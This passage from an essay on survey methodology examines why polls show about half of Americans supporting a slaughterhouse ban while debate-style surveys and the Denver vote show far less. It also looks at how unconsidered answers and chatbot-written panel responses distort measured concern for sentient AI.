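Support for a ban on slaughterhouses has barely changed since. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) reports 49.1% support in 2021 among people with an opinion. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017–2025* (Anthis and Ladak, 2026) provides data from 7,165 people in six waves. According to Our World in Data's *Bans on factory farming and slaughterhouses* (2026), the series also includes the opposite statement, "I oppose a ban on slaughterhouses", which lets researchers check for agreement bias.

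Repetition shows that the question reliably gets this answer, but not that half of Americans want a ban. Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, a report by a think tank, illustrates the problem with vegetarians. Between 2% and 6% of Americans call themselves vegetarian but report eating some meat when researchers ask about particular foods. Asking them again whether they are vegetarian would produce the same mistake. (This is also a problem for diet as a predictor, because only about 1% of Americans call themselves vegetarian and report eating no meat.)

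### What happened when researchers asked differently

In July 2022, Rethink Priorities asked 700 Americans from Prolific about a slaughterhouse ban in a format closer to a political debate. Respondents read that some members of Congress wanted the ban, along with a short explanation of what happens in slaughterhouses. They then read an argument that killing animals is wrong and can never be humane, and a reply that people have a right to eat meat and that current practices are humane. They could support the proposal, oppose it or say they didn't know. A random half also had to explain their answer, as did everyone in a second survey of 2,698 people.

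| Survey | Question | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis, 2017 | One-sentence statement | 47% of those with an opinion |
| Norwood and Murray, 2018 | One-sentence statement | 47%, or 34% after recoding |
| Ladak and Anthis, 2021 | One-sentence statement | 49% of those with an opinion |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Proposal with arguments | 20% weighted, 17% unweighted |
| Rethink Priorities, July 2022 | Proposal with arguments, explanation required | 8% weighted, 12% unweighted |
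| Rethink Priorities, August–September 2022 | Proposal with arguments, explanation required | 16% weighted, 17% unweighted |

Most of the fall in support occurred even when respondents did not have to explain their views. Counting people with no opinion in the total, support was 43% in the 2017 survey and about 20% among respondents who read the arguments but gave no reasons.

The extra effect of explaining is uncertain. The weighted figures of 20% and 8% look far apart, but the 95% range for the first is 11% to 35%. A range that wide implies that, after weighting, 350 respondents gave only about as much precision as 45 would have without it. The unweighted figures are more stable, and the difference between them, 16.5% against 11.5%, gives

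$$z=\frac{.165-.115}{\sqrt{\frac{.165\times .835}{350}+\frac{.115\times .885}{350}}}\approx 1.9$$

which just misses the usual threshold of 1.96. In these figures, the share who didn't know rose from 13% to 17% while opposition rose by only about one point. This would make sense if some supporters had no firm view and noticed it when they had to give reasons. In the weighted figures, however, the lost support went entirely to opposition.

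The larger fall has several possible causes, since the 2022 surveys changed the wording, the answer options and the panel at once. Prolific members were nine points less likely than Ipsos members to support a ban on sentient AI, so the panel might account for some of the drop, though probably not for more than 20 points. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the choice of arguments could also matter. Many people who dislike slaughterhouses don't think killing animals is always wrong, and an argument about cruelty might have persuaded more of them.

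An experiment within a single sample avoids most of these problems. *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* (Britton and Norwood, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 2,354 Americans. About half were given the original statement, and the rest were given a longer one, "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat." Agreement was significantly lower with the longer version. Reminding people of the consequences seems to lower agreement, but the longer version also adds a personal promise, which a person might reject while accepting the ban.

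Britton and Norwood also tested whether the original result came from earlier questions about animals' pain and discomfort, which might have put respondents in an idealistic mood. Question order had a tiny effect, about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale for a typical change in the preceding questions.

### Votes, money and wanting to look good

Denver voted in November 2024 on whether to ban slaughterhouses. The ban, proposed by the advocacy group Pro-Animal Future, would have closed a packing plant with 160 jobs by January 2026 (The Colorado Sun, 2024). In the count the day after the election, 35% of voters supported it (Axios, *Election results*, 2024). A ban on selling most new fur products got 42%.

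The result lies between the two sets of polls, but it does not show which is more accurate. Denver residents could have kept buying meat from elsewhere, which makes a local ban easier to support than a national one. Other voters may have cared about the animals but worried more about the jobs. Voters in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, came even closer to approving a ban on new slaughterhouses in 2022, with 48% in favour, but that campaign had little to do with animals. Its organisers objected to having a slaughterhouse nearby and had no problem with slaughterhouses outside the city, according to a comment that Rethink Priorities quotes.

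People say they would give away more money in hypothetical questions than they give when the money is real. In the 2017 survey, respondents imagined receiving $10 and said on average that they would give $5.97 (60%) to an organisation that helps farmed animals. When Pauketat and Anthis let people give away part of a real two-dollar bonus, the average gift was 29 cents (15%). However, the two surveys also differed in their samples and in the organisations on offer.

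Some of this generosity may reflect social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that other people would approve of. To reduce this bias, the 2017 survey's introduction did not mention the Sentience Institute or advocacy. The kind answer is usually obvious for animals but less so for AI, because concern for a robot could seem either compassionate or silly. The bias may therefore raise ratings of animals more than ratings of AI and make the average gap look wider than it is. If the people who most want to seem caring rate both highly, the bias would also strengthen the correlation between the two ratings.

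People whose behaviour contradicts their survey answers may still be sincere. Rethink Priorities cites research on the "vote-buy gap", in which many people vote to ban a kind of egg they buy themselves. A person can reasonably do both, because one shopper who switches to more expensive eggs changes almost nothing, whereas a ban applies to everyone. Norwood and Murray likewise note that surveys can reveal more about what people want from political institutions than about how they will behave. Some respondents may also have agreed with the slaughterhouse statement just to express disapproval of how the industry treats animals. They would then have real concern for animals but no settled view on a ban.

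### Opinions about something few people have considered

Respondents have even less experience to draw on when asked about sentient AI than when asked about slaughterhouses, whose products most Americans eat. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 48% reported no experience with robots or AIs, not even a conversation with or about one, and 40% were not sure whether sentient AI is possible. The 66% who supported a ban on developing sentient AI were answering a brief question, as were those who supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Many may not have considered whether the ban would affect the chatbots they use, or how anyone would tell that an AI is sentient.

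Researchers could test these opinions by describing what a bill would prohibit and the main arguments on each side, then asking a random half of respondents for their reasons. If support fell as far as it did for slaughterhouses, the 66% would be a poor guide to how people would vote. Support might also rise, since the arguments for a ban may be as new to respondents as those against it.

Unconsidered answers also affect predictors. Suppose that concern for animals and concern for AI correlate at .30 among the 60% of people who have thought about AI, while the other 40% answer the AI questions at random. If both groups have the same averages and spread, the correlation in the whole sample is

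$$r = .60\times .30 = .18$$

A factor that only weakly predicts concern for AI across a whole sample may therefore predict it much more strongly among people with settled views. Asking the same people twice, a few weeks apart, would help to identify those without settled views, because random answers tend to change. Predictors could also become stronger as people gain experience with AI, even if their values stay the same.

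### AI-written answers

Respondents in online panels can now have a chatbot answer for them or use software that completes whole surveys. An instruction to choose four dollars would catch a person who is skimming, but not a language model that processes every word. Asking for reasons is no longer a safe test either, since chatbots can easily write them. The 2022 slaughterhouse surveys avoided this problem because they predate ChatGPT's release. The 2024 AIMS samples were collected after it, and AI-written answers could be one of the unmeasured reasons the two panels differed.

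The effect on correlations depends on what the chatbots write. If 10% of answers were AI-written and random, a true correlation of .30 would fall to about .27. But chatbots tend to answer in consistent ways, which can create a correlation instead. Let *s* be the share of AI-written responses, and suppose that these rate both animals and AI higher than people do by *d* standard deviations. If the two ratings are otherwise unrelated and equally spread in both groups, the survey will show a correlation of

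$$r=\frac{s(1-s)\,d^2}{1+s(1-s)\,d^2}$$

With *s* at .10 and *d* at 1, this comes to about .08. If chatbots rated animals higher than people do and AI lower, the false correlation would be negative. That is quite possible, because developers can train their models to answer questions about AI sentience in a particular way. A survey about moral concern for AI would then partly record the developers' choices. Interviews by telephone or in person would make it harder for chatbots to take part, but respondents may worry more about sounding silly when they have to tell another person how much robots matter.
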